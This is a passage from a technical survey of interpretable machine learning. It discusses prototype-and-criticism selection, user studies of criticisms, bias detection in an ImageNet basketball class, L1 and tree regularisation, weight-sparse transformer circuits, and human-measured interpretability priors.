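To choose several criticisms at once, Kim and colleagues add up their absolute witness values and include a term that rewards diversity. For a set C of criticisms, the method maximises

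Σ_{l in C} |f(x_l)| + log det K_C

Here K_C is the table of similarities between the criticisms, and det is its determinant, which shrinks towards zero as the rows of the table become more alike. For two criticisms with similarity k, each with a similarity of 1 to itself, the added term is log(1 − k²). It is −0.0003 for a similarity of 0.02, −0.15 for 0.37, and −3.9 for 0.99. With a Gaussian kernel, no witness value exceeds 1 in absolute value, so two criticisms together can contribute at most 2. The term therefore effectively rules out near-duplicates, such as two frames of the same auklet taken a second apart.

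The diversity term can also change the choice in less extreme cases. Users can choose prototypes in other ways, so suppose someone picks 6 by hand as the only prototype and asks for two criticisms. The points 0, 1 and 2 have witness values of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.35. Without the diversity term, the best pair is 1 with either 0 or 2, which scores 0.78. With the term, that score drops to 0.64, and the best pair is 0 and 2, which scores 0.69.

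The greedy search misses the better pair because it takes 1 first. Kim and colleagues point out that the combined score is still submodular, but the 63 per cent guarantee also requires that adding a point never lower the score, and adding a near-duplicate lowers it. Jitkrittum lists the effect of omitting the diversity term as an open question. Even so, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still describes criticisms as points that maximise a witness function plus a term favouring diversity.

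The results are easy to interpret on photographs. Kim and colleagues ran the method on two dog breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion for one breed, and dogs in costumes for the other. Bodria and colleagues describe a run on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled pictures, where many of the aeroplane criticisms showed a white background or an unusually shaped plane. They reasonably conclude that most planes in the collection are passenger planes in the sky. They also write that the sky background is "important for the plane", but a classifier need not rely on it.

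### Outliers, errors and boundary cases

It is easy to confuse criticisms with other kinds of unusual example:

| Kind of example | What defines it | Depends on prototypes? | Depends on a classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | The prototypes misrepresent how dense the data are around it | Yes | No |
| Outlier | It lies far from almost all other data | No | No |
| Misclassified case | A classifier gives it the wrong label | No | Yes |
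| Near-boundary case | A small change would alter its predicted label | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual | It is a changed version of one input that receives a different label | No | Yes |

Outliers are the concept closest to criticisms, and the point 6 is both an outlier and, with one prototype, a criticism. But its witness value is 0.25 only because it makes up a quarter of the data. A point that resembles no other has a witness value of 1/n, which is 0.001 in a collection of 1,000 photographs. If that collection also contains 50 very similar photographs of auklets in flight, and no prototype resembles them, each has a witness value of about 0.05. The method will therefore select a photograph from such a group before a single outlier.

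Lloyd and Ghahramani observed the same tendency. When they refitted the normal distribution to Newcomb's measurements without the two outliers, the test detected no significant discrepancy (p ≈ 0.5), although the model fit the outliers very badly. They consider this a reasonable trade-off, because a test for every kind of discrepancy is weak at detecting any one kind.

As with prototypes, a very narrow kernel makes the choice of criticisms close to arbitrary, because every point outside the prototype set then has a witness value close to 1/n. A narrow kernel might explain why Kim and colleagues describe the criticisms they chose from a set of handwritten digits as outliers.

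Misclassified cases are not necessarily criticisms, since a classifier can get an ordinary photograph wrong. People also often mislabel boundary cases as criticisms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) calls two customers in a credit example criticisms because they are so alike that a model might put them in either class. But such customers may lie in the middle of the data, next to a prototype.

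A counterfactual explains one decision by showing a change that would have altered it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a two-year loan of $5,000 and learns that the system would have granted $4,500 over one year. Many methods look for the smallest change that alters the label, which often produces an artificial case just across the decision boundary. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals for misclassified drawings, people made larger changes that brought the drawing closer to a prototype of the other class.

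Some methods combine several of these ideas. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *MARGIN*, find criticisms in three steps:

1. Link each data point to its nearest neighbours.
2. For each point, remove it and its neighbours from the data, and calculate the MMD between what remains and the same set with the point put back.
3. Compare this value with the values at neighbouring points. Where it changes sharply, the point is a criticism.

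Anirudh and colleagues expect criticisms to include boundary cases, outliers and examples from thinly sampled regions. To test their criticisms of the postal digits, they trained a classifier only on those criticisms. It made more errors on new digits than one trained on MMD-critic's criticisms, which they count as a success because criticisms should be poor guides to the rest of the data. But training on mislabeled digits would cause even more errors. The test scores examples higher when a classifier learns less from them, and it involved no human participants.

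### The pilot study of 2016

Kim and colleagues tested criticisms on people in a pilot study with four participants, all men (three in their slides). Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture drawn at random from one of the groups. Participants had to say which group it belonged to, as quickly and accurately as they could. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

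Participants saw the groups in four conditions. One showed all the images, 100 for each species. The other three showed prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, or randomly chosen images, with the same number of images in each. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The order of the conditions was balanced across participants to offset the effect of learning.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
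|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

Participants were most accurate when shown prototypes and criticisms, and in a survey they preferred this condition to seeing random images or all images. One wrote that criticisms "made it easier to locate the defining features" of a group. Seeing every image was no better than seeing a few random ones, and took longer.

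Participants were 87.5 per cent accurate with prototypes and criticisms, and 75 per cent accurate with prototypes alone. This is the most important comparison for criticisms, but the evidence is very weak. If the 72 scored answers were spread evenly over the conditions, each condition had 18, and the gap is about two answers. Kim and colleagues themselves call the two results "relatively similar". Criticisms also slowed participants down by about a third. Participants gave 0.72 correct answers per minute with prototypes alone and 0.64 with both, so neither condition is clearly better if interpretability is defined by speed as well as accuracy.

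Two NIPS reviewers of the paper by Kim and colleagues raised a different problem. One wrote that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The random-image condition doesn't rule this out, because it didn't include prototypes. Isolating the value of the selection method would have required a condition that combined prototypes with random images. The same reviewer urged Kim and colleagues to look into psychological research on how people learn categories from examples and non-examples.

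The other reviewer thought that the procedure for choosing criticisms looked like outlier selection and complained that the paper didn't compare it with any outlier detector. The reviewer called the rival methods in the paper possible straw men because they all choose prototypes. In their slides, Kim and colleagues list a comparison with outlier methods, tested on people, as future work.

### A larger comparison

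In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran a similar task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed six images from each of six classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Participants assigned a new image to one of the classes, so chance accuracy was again about 17 per cent. Stock and Cisse kept only answers that took between 20 seconds and three minutes, which left 1,600 answers across seven conditions, or about 230 in each.

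They compared MMD-critic with two methods that use a trained classifier. The adversarial method changes a photograph's pixels in small steps, each designed to push the classifier towards a mistake. Photographs the classifier still gets right after ten steps serve as prototypes, and those it gets wrong after one step serve as criticisms. The other method uses the classifier's confidence, which is above 0.9 for prototypes and below 0.1 for criticisms. Participants saw either six prototypes per class or three prototypes and three criticisms.

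| Selection method | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Random images | 49.8% (no such split) | |

In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms helped people only with the adversarial method. With the other two methods, people did slightly worse, although Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms "always helps". They also conclude that the adversarial method represents classes better than MMD-critic does. It scored highest, but each percentage has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so even its lead of 6.4 points over MMD-critic with criticisms could easily be chance.

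Averaged over the three methods, participants scored 52.4 per cent with criticisms and 53.5 per cent without. If the answers were independent, the true effect is probably between a loss of six points and a gain of four. This range is hard to reconcile with the pilot's gain of 12.5 points, although the pilot used different classes and participants.

The adversarial method also chooses a different kind of criticism from MMD-critic. It picks photographs whose label changes after one small step, which lie near the decision boundary whether or not the prototypes represent them well. So even if the method's small gain were real, it would not support the argument that people need to see what the prototypes miss.

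Both studies kept the number of images fixed, so every criticism replaced a prototype (or, in the pilot, a random image). They therefore tested whether a criticism helps more than an additional prototype, which is a harder standard than whether it helps at all. More prototypes can show some of what criticisms show, as in the four-point example, where 6 is first a criticism and then a prototype. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, suggests showing several variations of the typical example for a prediction, which would also show variety without a separate category of criticisms.

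These tests also don't directly check the argument for criticisms. Over-generalisation should cause mistakes on unusual cases, such as failing to recognise a dog in a costume. But both studies drew their test images at random, so most were presumably ordinary, and neither reported accuracy on the unusual ones separately. Criticisms could help people with rare cases and hurt them slightly on common ones without changing the average much. A better test would include enough rare cases to measure both effects.

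### Looking for bias

Criticisms may be more useful for finding problems than for teaching categories. Stock and Cisse used their adversarial method to examine how a classifier had learned the class "basketball". In the training photographs for this class, 53 per cent showed at least one black person and 55 per cent at least one white person. The examples that the method selected were far less balanced:

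| Basketball photographs | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

This suggested that the classifier treated black players as typical of basketball. To check, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet that differed mainly in people's skin colour. The classifier labelled every picture with a black person as basketball and gave the other pictures different labels. Stock and Cisse did not establish the cause, but they suggest that black people may appear more often in the basketball class than in the others.

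Here the contrast between prototypes and criticisms gave people an idea they could test on the classifier. The evidence is limited because Stock and Cisse inspected only a small selection of examples and chose the pairs themselves. The method also needed the classifier to select the examples, since black and white people appeared about equally often in the training photographs.

No controlled test of criticisms on people seems to have followed Stock and Cisse's, but later work has used criticisms in training. In *SAMOSA*, Kim, Khanna and Agiollo (2025) choose which unlabelled images are worth paying someone to label by looking for what they call atypical criticisms, such as white tigers when most of the labelled tigers are orange. To find them, they train two copies of a network with different optimisation methods and select the images on which the copies disagree most. As people label more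 images, those images stop being unusual, and the next round turns up different ones. The method improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent over the best earlier methods, so unusual examples can help a classifier learn.

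## Interpretability priors written as formulas

Prototypes and criticisms can help a person understand a dataset or a model, but they don't change the model. An interpretability prior, the factor p(M) in the product p(X|M) · p(M), affects which model is chosen during training.

Training may compare thousands of candidate models, so a computer has to be able to calculate p(M) without asking anyone. That calls for a proxy, a computable stand-in for interpretability. Lage and colleagues list several that researchers have used, such as the depth of a decision tree or the amount of overlap between decision rules. Any such count c(M) can be turned into a prior:

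p(M) ∝ exp(−λ · c(M))

The constant λ sets how much better a more complex model must fit the data to be chosen over a simpler one. If c(M) is the number of questions in a decision tree and λ is 0.5, each extra question divides the prior by 1.65. A tree with three extra questions is then chosen only if it makes the observed data at least about 4.5 times as probable as the smaller tree does.

Although statisticians usually read a prior as a belief about which models are likely to be true, an interpretability prior can instead express a preference for models that people can understand. For example, a doctor may expect the causes of sepsis to be complicated and still want a short decision tree.

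### The Laplace prior and the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty is the standard example. A logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so a feature with a weight of zero drops out. The Laplace prior on a single weight is

p(w) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|w|)

For two independent weights, the joint prior is the product of two such terms. Its negative logarithm is

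−log p(w₁, w₂) = λ|w₁| + λ|w₂| − 2 log(λ/2)

The last term is the same for all weights, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. Maximising the likelihood times the prior therefore means minimising the training loss plus the L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂|).

Suppose that the loss, measured from its lowest point, is ½(w₁ − 2)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)², and that λ = 1. Without the prior, the best weights are 2 and 0.5. With it, they are 1 and 0:

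| w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 | 1.625 |

Each weight shrinks until the loss rises as fast as the penalty falls, or until the weight reaches zero. w₁ stops at 1, but w₂ shrinks to zero because the loss rises by at most 0.5 per unit along the way while the penalty falls by 1. A Gaussian prior, which gives the L2 penalty ½λw², would produce weights of 1 and 0.25 and keep both features, since the slope of its penalty decreases as a weight approaches zero.

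In the example, the L1 penalty removes the weak weight but also halves the useful one. It also does not distinguish between two features that always occur together, like the orange square and the horn on the auklet's bill. If each is a yes-or-no feature, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, and weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all have the same penalty. To rule out the square, someone would have to mark it as irrelevant and penalise its influence, as Ross (2018) does in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*.

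### Tree regularisation

Zeroing some weights does little for a reader of a neural network, because even a few dozen units have too many connections to step through. In 2017, Wu, Hughes and colleagues, in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed penalising a network according to how long a decision tree has to be to imitate it. They calculate the penalty, called tree regularisation, as follows:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
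2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces these predictions.
3. Count the questions that each input passes on its way through the tree, and take the average.

This average path length differs from the size of the tree. Suppose a tree has three questions, and six out of ten patients get an answer after one question, two after two questions and two after all three. The average path length is 1.6. In a balanced tree with three questions, every patient would answer two, so the average would be 2. Wu and colleagues chose path length because counting all the questions could penalise an accurate tree that is quick for most patients but needs involved logic for a few.

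Ordinary training can't use the path length directly. It adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in that weight would affect the penalty, but a slight change usually leaves every yes-or-no prediction, and therefore the tree, the same. Occasionally a prediction flips and the path length jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network, the surrogate, to estimate the path length from all the main network's weights. They train it on recent sets of weights from the main network and some random ones, each paired with its true path length. The surrogate's estimate varies smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training can reduce it.

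They tested the method on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The data included hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and the treatment histories of 53,236 people with HIV. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). On sepsis, AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with the L1 or L2 penalty at path lengths of 2 to 10. For predicting a dangerously low count of immune cells in HIV patients, AUC was 0.03 to 0.15 higher at path lengths of 10 to 15. Decision trees trained directly on the data also usually did worse than the method. The method less than doubled the training time.

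The tree still only approximates its network. They agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for death in hospital, where their predictions differed for about one patient in five. It is hard to say whether 81 per cent is good without knowing how often the network predicts death, because a tree that always predicted survival might agree with it as often. If the network's yes-or-no predictions are more accurate than the tree's, the whole advantage comes from cases where they disagree, which the tree can't explain.

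Wu and colleagues conclude that their models are easier for people to simulate than models with L1 or L2 penalties. But they measured ease of simulation by path length, the quantity their method minimises. The human evidence is a consultation with a sepsis specialist, who said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing. He found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used four measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital looked wrong to him because it gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The tree was therefore useful for checking the model, but nobody tested whether he could predict the network's outputs.

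Some networks have no short tree that imitates them well. For these, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) fits a separate tree to each of several regions, such as surgical and cardiac patients, which experts can define in advance. It penalises only the region with the longest average path. Penalising the sum over regions sometimes made one region trivial, with everyone in it given the same prediction. On artificial data made of five rectangles, replacing the single-tree penalty with the regional one raised accuracy from 85 to 93 per cent and lengthened the average path from 6.3 to 8.2 questions.

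An intensive-care doctor who looked at nine regional trees said the regions matched his categories of patients, and asked for oxygen to appear higher in one tree. An HIV doctor could follow the logic of the trees for his field. These reactions are encouraging, but they come from two people, with no comparison group.

### The argument for proxies

The argument for all these penalties is roughly that people can deal with only a few items at a time, and a proxy counts the items they must deal with in a model. Lowering the count should therefore make the model easier to understand, and people who understand a model should make better use of it.

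The limit on working memory, about seven items, matters when someone has to hold a whole model in mind. On its own it is a weak reason to prefer short paths in a decision tree, because a person following a path answers one question at a time and can forget the earlier ones. A better reason is that errors accumulate. If a reader gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, they get the whole path right about 90 per cent of the time with five steps and 60 per cent with 25, the longest path that Wu and colleagues consider short enough to follow by hand.

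An experiment by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) provides direct evidence that step counts track difficulty. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, they had 1,000 participants work out a model's prediction by hand, and then how it would change if the input changed slightly. People were less accurate when a model needed more operations. This supports using step counts for forward simulation. It doesn't show which count to use, and Lage and colleagues found that different proxies can rank the same models differently.

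People don't always like the models that score well, though. In *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*, Lavrac (1999) reports that physicians often disliked short trees because the trees described patients in too little detail. One specialist in rheumatic diseases judged many computer-generated trees "unnatural", although they were significantly more accurate than medical experts. The researchers explained that they had pruned the trees to improve accuracy, and encouraged the specialist to put branches back. The specialist preferred the resulting larger trees, even though they were less accurate.

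Lage and colleagues cite this case as a sign that proxies don't fully capture interpretability. The evidence is one specialist's preference, which Lavrac retells from an earlier study, and nobody measured whether the specialist could follow the larger trees better. The same physicians' preferences suggest what was missing. They liked explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which lists how strongly every recorded feature counts for or against a diagnosis, because this resembled how they diagnose patients.

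A much larger study, reported in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (Fürnkranz, 2020), found a similar but weaker pattern. In about 3,000 judgements, crowd workers showed no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that includes it. If so, the preference for longer rules is a bias, and a designer who follows it would produce rules that seem more plausible but are no better understood.

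So the evidence on preferences counts against the claim that shorter models are more convincing. The results of Slack and colleagues concern what people can work out, and every step of the argument except the last relies only on results of that kind.

### Simple models and better decisions

The argument is weakest at its last step, from understanding a model to using it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this step in four experiments with 3,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices using a model with either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, for example $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in nearly all cases, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model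 was presented.

In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model did best, as the argument for proxies implies. Those who saw all the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. So a small number of features is a good proxy for how well people can simulate a model whose workings they can see.

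Better simulation did not lead to better use. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although on average they would have done better to follow it. The experiments also included odd apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. On these, seeing the coefficients often made people worse at correcting the model:

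| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Typical US prices | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature models only | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No clear difference |

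Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload makes people miss what is odd about an apartment. The warning's success fits that explanation. But the model in the fourth experiment used only two features, so showing its coefficients added only a few numbers to the apartment's details. People who are looking at the coefficients may simply look less carefully at the apartment. Whatever the cause, a simple warning largely prevented the problem, while keeping the model to two features did not.

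The participants were laypeople who had to price one apartment after another. Coefficients can help a great deal with a different task, auditing a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments by seeing from the coefficients how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box.

### Language models with few connections

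Tree regularisation suits inputs that mean something to a reader, such as a breathing rate. Wu and colleagues left inputs like pixels to future work. The internal signals of language models are even harder to read, and recent research on these models has gone back to sparsity. In the most developed example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue Python code.

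In an ordinary transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually lower the limit on how many can be nonzero, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. As a prior, the limit rules out every model that exceeds it and treats the others alike. In the two-weight example, a limit of one nonzero weight would give 2 and 0, without the shrinkage that L1 causes.

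To see what had become readable, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

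The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

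Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also tested their understanding of a circuit that decides how many brackets should close a list. They had worked out that the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would make the model close too many. These tests are stronger evidence of understanding than the small size of the circuits, because someone with the wrong explanation would have been unlikely to predict the errors.

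But the readers were the researchers themselves. They picked three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main paper reports no experiment with other people. Even these circuits varied in readability. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

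A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it more readable but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They also expect complex behaviour to need very large circuits, which people may be able to read only with the help of automated tools. In that case, evidence about how many steps a person can follow would no longer be enough to determine how small a circuit has to be.

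Sparse models need more compute than ordinary ones. A possible way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple maps that translate between their internal signals. When Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and they call the results preliminary.

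Other researchers have built interpretability into language models through different constraints. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 model whose activation function keeps most neurons inactive at any one time, and a 2023 method for training transformers that work like short programs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) builds directly on the OpenAI work and asks whether single weights can be explained. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained in weight-sparse models, including OpenAI's, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The paper adds that the zeros are trivially interpretable, but counting them is not very informative, since in a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 they make up 99.9 per cent of the weights whether or not anyone can explain the rest.

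## Interpretability priors measured on people

Path length, tree size and similar formulas are guesses about what people find easy. Lage and colleagues instead show people a candidate model, time how long they take to predict its outputs, and calculate the prior p(M) from those times.

The obstacle is cost. A computer can work out the path lengths of a thousand trees in moments, but every new value of this prior requires a small user study. Lage and colleagues therefore designed their method to need few of these studies:

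1. Train several hundred models and keep those that are accurate enough.
2. Give people a short quiz on one of the models and record their response times.
3. Use the times collected so far to predict the times for all the untested models.
4. Choose the next model to test from these predictions, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, pick the tested model with the best score.

### A threshold for accuracy

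In step 1, the likelihood p(X|M) depends on the model's error rate e, the share of examples it gets wrong:

p(X|M) = (1/Z) exp(−C · L(e))

Z and C are constants, and L is a loss with three parts:

- L(e) = 0 if e is at most (1 − β)ε
- L(e) = (e − (1 − β)ε)² / (4βε) if e is between (1 − β)ε and (1 + β)ε
- L(e) = e − ε if e is larger than that

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the loss is zero for error rates up to 5 per cent, 0.0125 for an error rate of 10 per cent, and 0.1 for one of 20 per cent. A tree that is right 96 per cent of the time therefore has the same likelihood as a perfect one.

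Lage and colleagues discard every model below the accuracy threshold. The remaining models all have the same likelihood, so their ranking depends only on the prior p(M). A penalty such as L1 instead trades fit against simplicity at a fixed rate. A threshold suits a user who needs 95 per cent accuracy and has little use for more, but it would be a poor choice in a hospital where every additional correct diagnosis matters.

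The trees for one dataset had to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous. The accuracy threshold was 95 per cent, although the best trees were always right. The trees for another had to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. There the threshold was 80 per cent and the best trees reached 83. Lage and colleagues trained 500 trees for each dataset and randomly varied settings such as the maximum depth, because the search can only find a readable tree if the pool contains one.

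### A score in seconds

Lage and colleagues call their measure the human-interpretability score (HIS). For an input x and a model M, it is

HIS(x, M) = T − t(x, M), or 0 if t(x, M) is greater than T

Here t is the average time people take to predict the model's label for x, and T is a cap that limits the effect of outliers. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average score over a sample of inputs. With a cap of 60 seconds, three inputs that take 10, 20 and 90 seconds score 50, 40 and 0, so the model's average score is 30.

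The score does not depend on whether the answers are right. Someone who clicked at random after one second would give any model a score of 59. This probably mattered little in the experiments, where participants were right more than 85 per cent of the time, but with less careful participants the search could favour models on which people guess quickly.

### Local trees for neural networks

People can follow a decision tree but not a neural network, so for networks they would see a small tree that imitates the network around a single input. Tree regularisation, by contrast, fits one tree to the whole network or to a large region. Lage and colleagues build each local tree as follows:

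1. Sample 10,000 points around the input, in an area set by its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Check whether the network gives each point the same label as the input. If more than three quarters of the points get the same result, treat the input as far from the decision boundary and don't build a tree.
3. Otherwise, fit deeper and deeper trees, up to ten levels, until one agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of the points held back for checking.

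An input far from the boundary gets the full score T, as if predicting its label took no time. If q is the share of inputs near the boundary and t is the average response time for those inputs, the score of the whole network is

q(T − t) + (1 − q)T = T − qt

If the cap is 60 seconds, a network with 30 per cent of inputs near its boundary and answers that take 20 seconds scores 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54. A network with 60 per cent of inputs near its boundary and answers that take 10 seconds gets the same score, since 60 − 0.6 × 10 = 54.

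Whether these networks are equally interpretable depends on who uses them. The score ranks networks by qt, the average time per input when inputs far from the boundary count as zero. Both networks average 6 seconds, so they take the same effort for someone who works through random inputs. But a loan applicant whom the bank narrowly rejected is near the boundary, and would need 20 seconds to follow the first network and 10 to follow the second. An auditor who worries about decisions that hinge on small details might prefer the first network, because it makes half as many such decisions.

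Counting inputs far from the boundary as zero is also generous, because a person still has to know which label the network gives to nearly everything around such an input.

### Choosing the next model to test

The predictions in step 3 come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known values at similar points, and also estimates how uncertain it is about each. Here the points are models. Lage and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel on feature importances, so two trees are similar if they rely on the same features to the same degree. For each untested model, the process gives an expected response time μ and a standard deviation σ. The next model to test is the one with the lowest value of

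μ − κσ

They set κ to 1. Subtracting σ favours models whose response times are still uncertain, which might turn out to be very short.

Suppose response times average 16 seconds across models, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and people have so far tested only model A. Model B's similarity to A is 0.9, and model C's is 0.1.

| Time for A | B: μ and σ | B: μ − σ | C: μ and σ | C: μ − σ | Test next |
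|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 12.4 and 1.7 | 10.7 | 15.6 and 4.0 | 11.6 | B |
| 16 s | 16.0 and 1.7 | 14.3 | 16.0 and 4.0 | 12.0 | C |

If A is quick to read, the search next tests B, which is close to A. If A is only average, B probably is too, so the search moves on to C, about which almost nothing is known.

Two of the settings may make the predictions less reliable. The process treats each measured time as practically exact, even though it is an average over a handful of people. Feature importances also reveal little about a tree's size, so a short tree and a long one can count as nearly identical. Lage and colleagues list better similarity measures as future work.

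### When proxies disagree

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations with four proxies: average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features the model uses. In each simulation, one proxy stood in for the true human score. They used the mushroom and census datasets, an artificial dataset, and a forest cover dataset, for which the models were neural networks.

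To see what happens if someone optimises the wrong proxy, they first took the best model by one proxy and looked up its rank under another. Sometimes it ranked far down the list.

In the next simulation they calculated the right proxy on only a few inputs, as a human study would have to. Choosing a model by this rough estimate worked better than choosing one by the exact value of the wrong proxy. This held for every dataset, although the neural networks needed more inputs than the trees.

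This is the main argument for measuring people, but it accounts only for error from the choice of inputs. Human measurements also vary with who is answering, how tired they are and how often they have done the task. The simulations therefore show that a few inputs can be enough, but they don't show that measuring a few people is enough.

Lage and colleagues also tested the search itself, running it 100 times for ten rounds with each proxy as the target. It found better models than picking ten at random.

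### Ten rounds with people

The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushrooms. In each of ten rounds, everyone answered eight questions about one decision tree. They saw the tree and the relevant feature values, and gave the tree's prediction. At the end, they answered the same kind of questions about two comparison trees that scored best on a proxy. The neural networks were not tested with people, so their local trees have been evaluated only in simulation.

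Average response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets, which practice could explain. As a check, one person took the same quiz ten times and became about two seconds faster. Lage and colleagues consider this small next to the differences between models, but a test of one person is limited evidence against a practice effect.

The search did not use the proxies, but the models it chose later scored better on them. On the mushroom data it ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and on the census data with a tree that used the fewest features. Lage and colleagues conclude that different kinds of simplicity may matter for different datasets.

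The evidence for this is weak. None of the differences in response time was statistically significant, and Lage and colleagues report only "trends towards different proxy notions of interpretability". They ran the search with people once per dataset, so the two runs might have ended differently only because they began with different trees. They also did no run with people in which the trees were chosen at random, so the study does not show how much the Gaussian process contributed.

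The final trees were only about as quick to read as the best of the proxy trees. The human measurements seem to have helped mainly by guiding the search to a suitable proxy without anyone having to name it. If so, much of the benefit could come from finding the best tree for each of the four proxies, testing those four trees on people and keeping the one they read fastest, which would take four quizzes instead of ten. The full search would still be worthwhile if what people find easy matches none of the known proxies, but there was no sign of that in either run.

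### Small expert groups and crowds

Lage and colleagues originally planned to use Amazon Mechanical Turk. In their pilot, each worker earned $2 for answering 16 questions about one tree. After exclusions, 33 workers remained for a tree with a medium average path length and 24 for a tree with a long one.

| Tree | Mean time | Standard error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium paths | 31.6 s | 3.0 s | 26.9 s |
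| Long paths | 30.9 s | 2.3 s | 30.3 s |

The tree with longer paths had a slightly lower mean time but a higher median time. The difference in means is 0.7 seconds with a standard error of about 3.8, so the pilot doesn't show which tree is easier. With this much variation, reducing the standard error to one second would take more than 400 people per tree, or over $800 in payments. Lage and colleagues estimated that one full search would cost around $1,000 even with samples as small as the pilot's.

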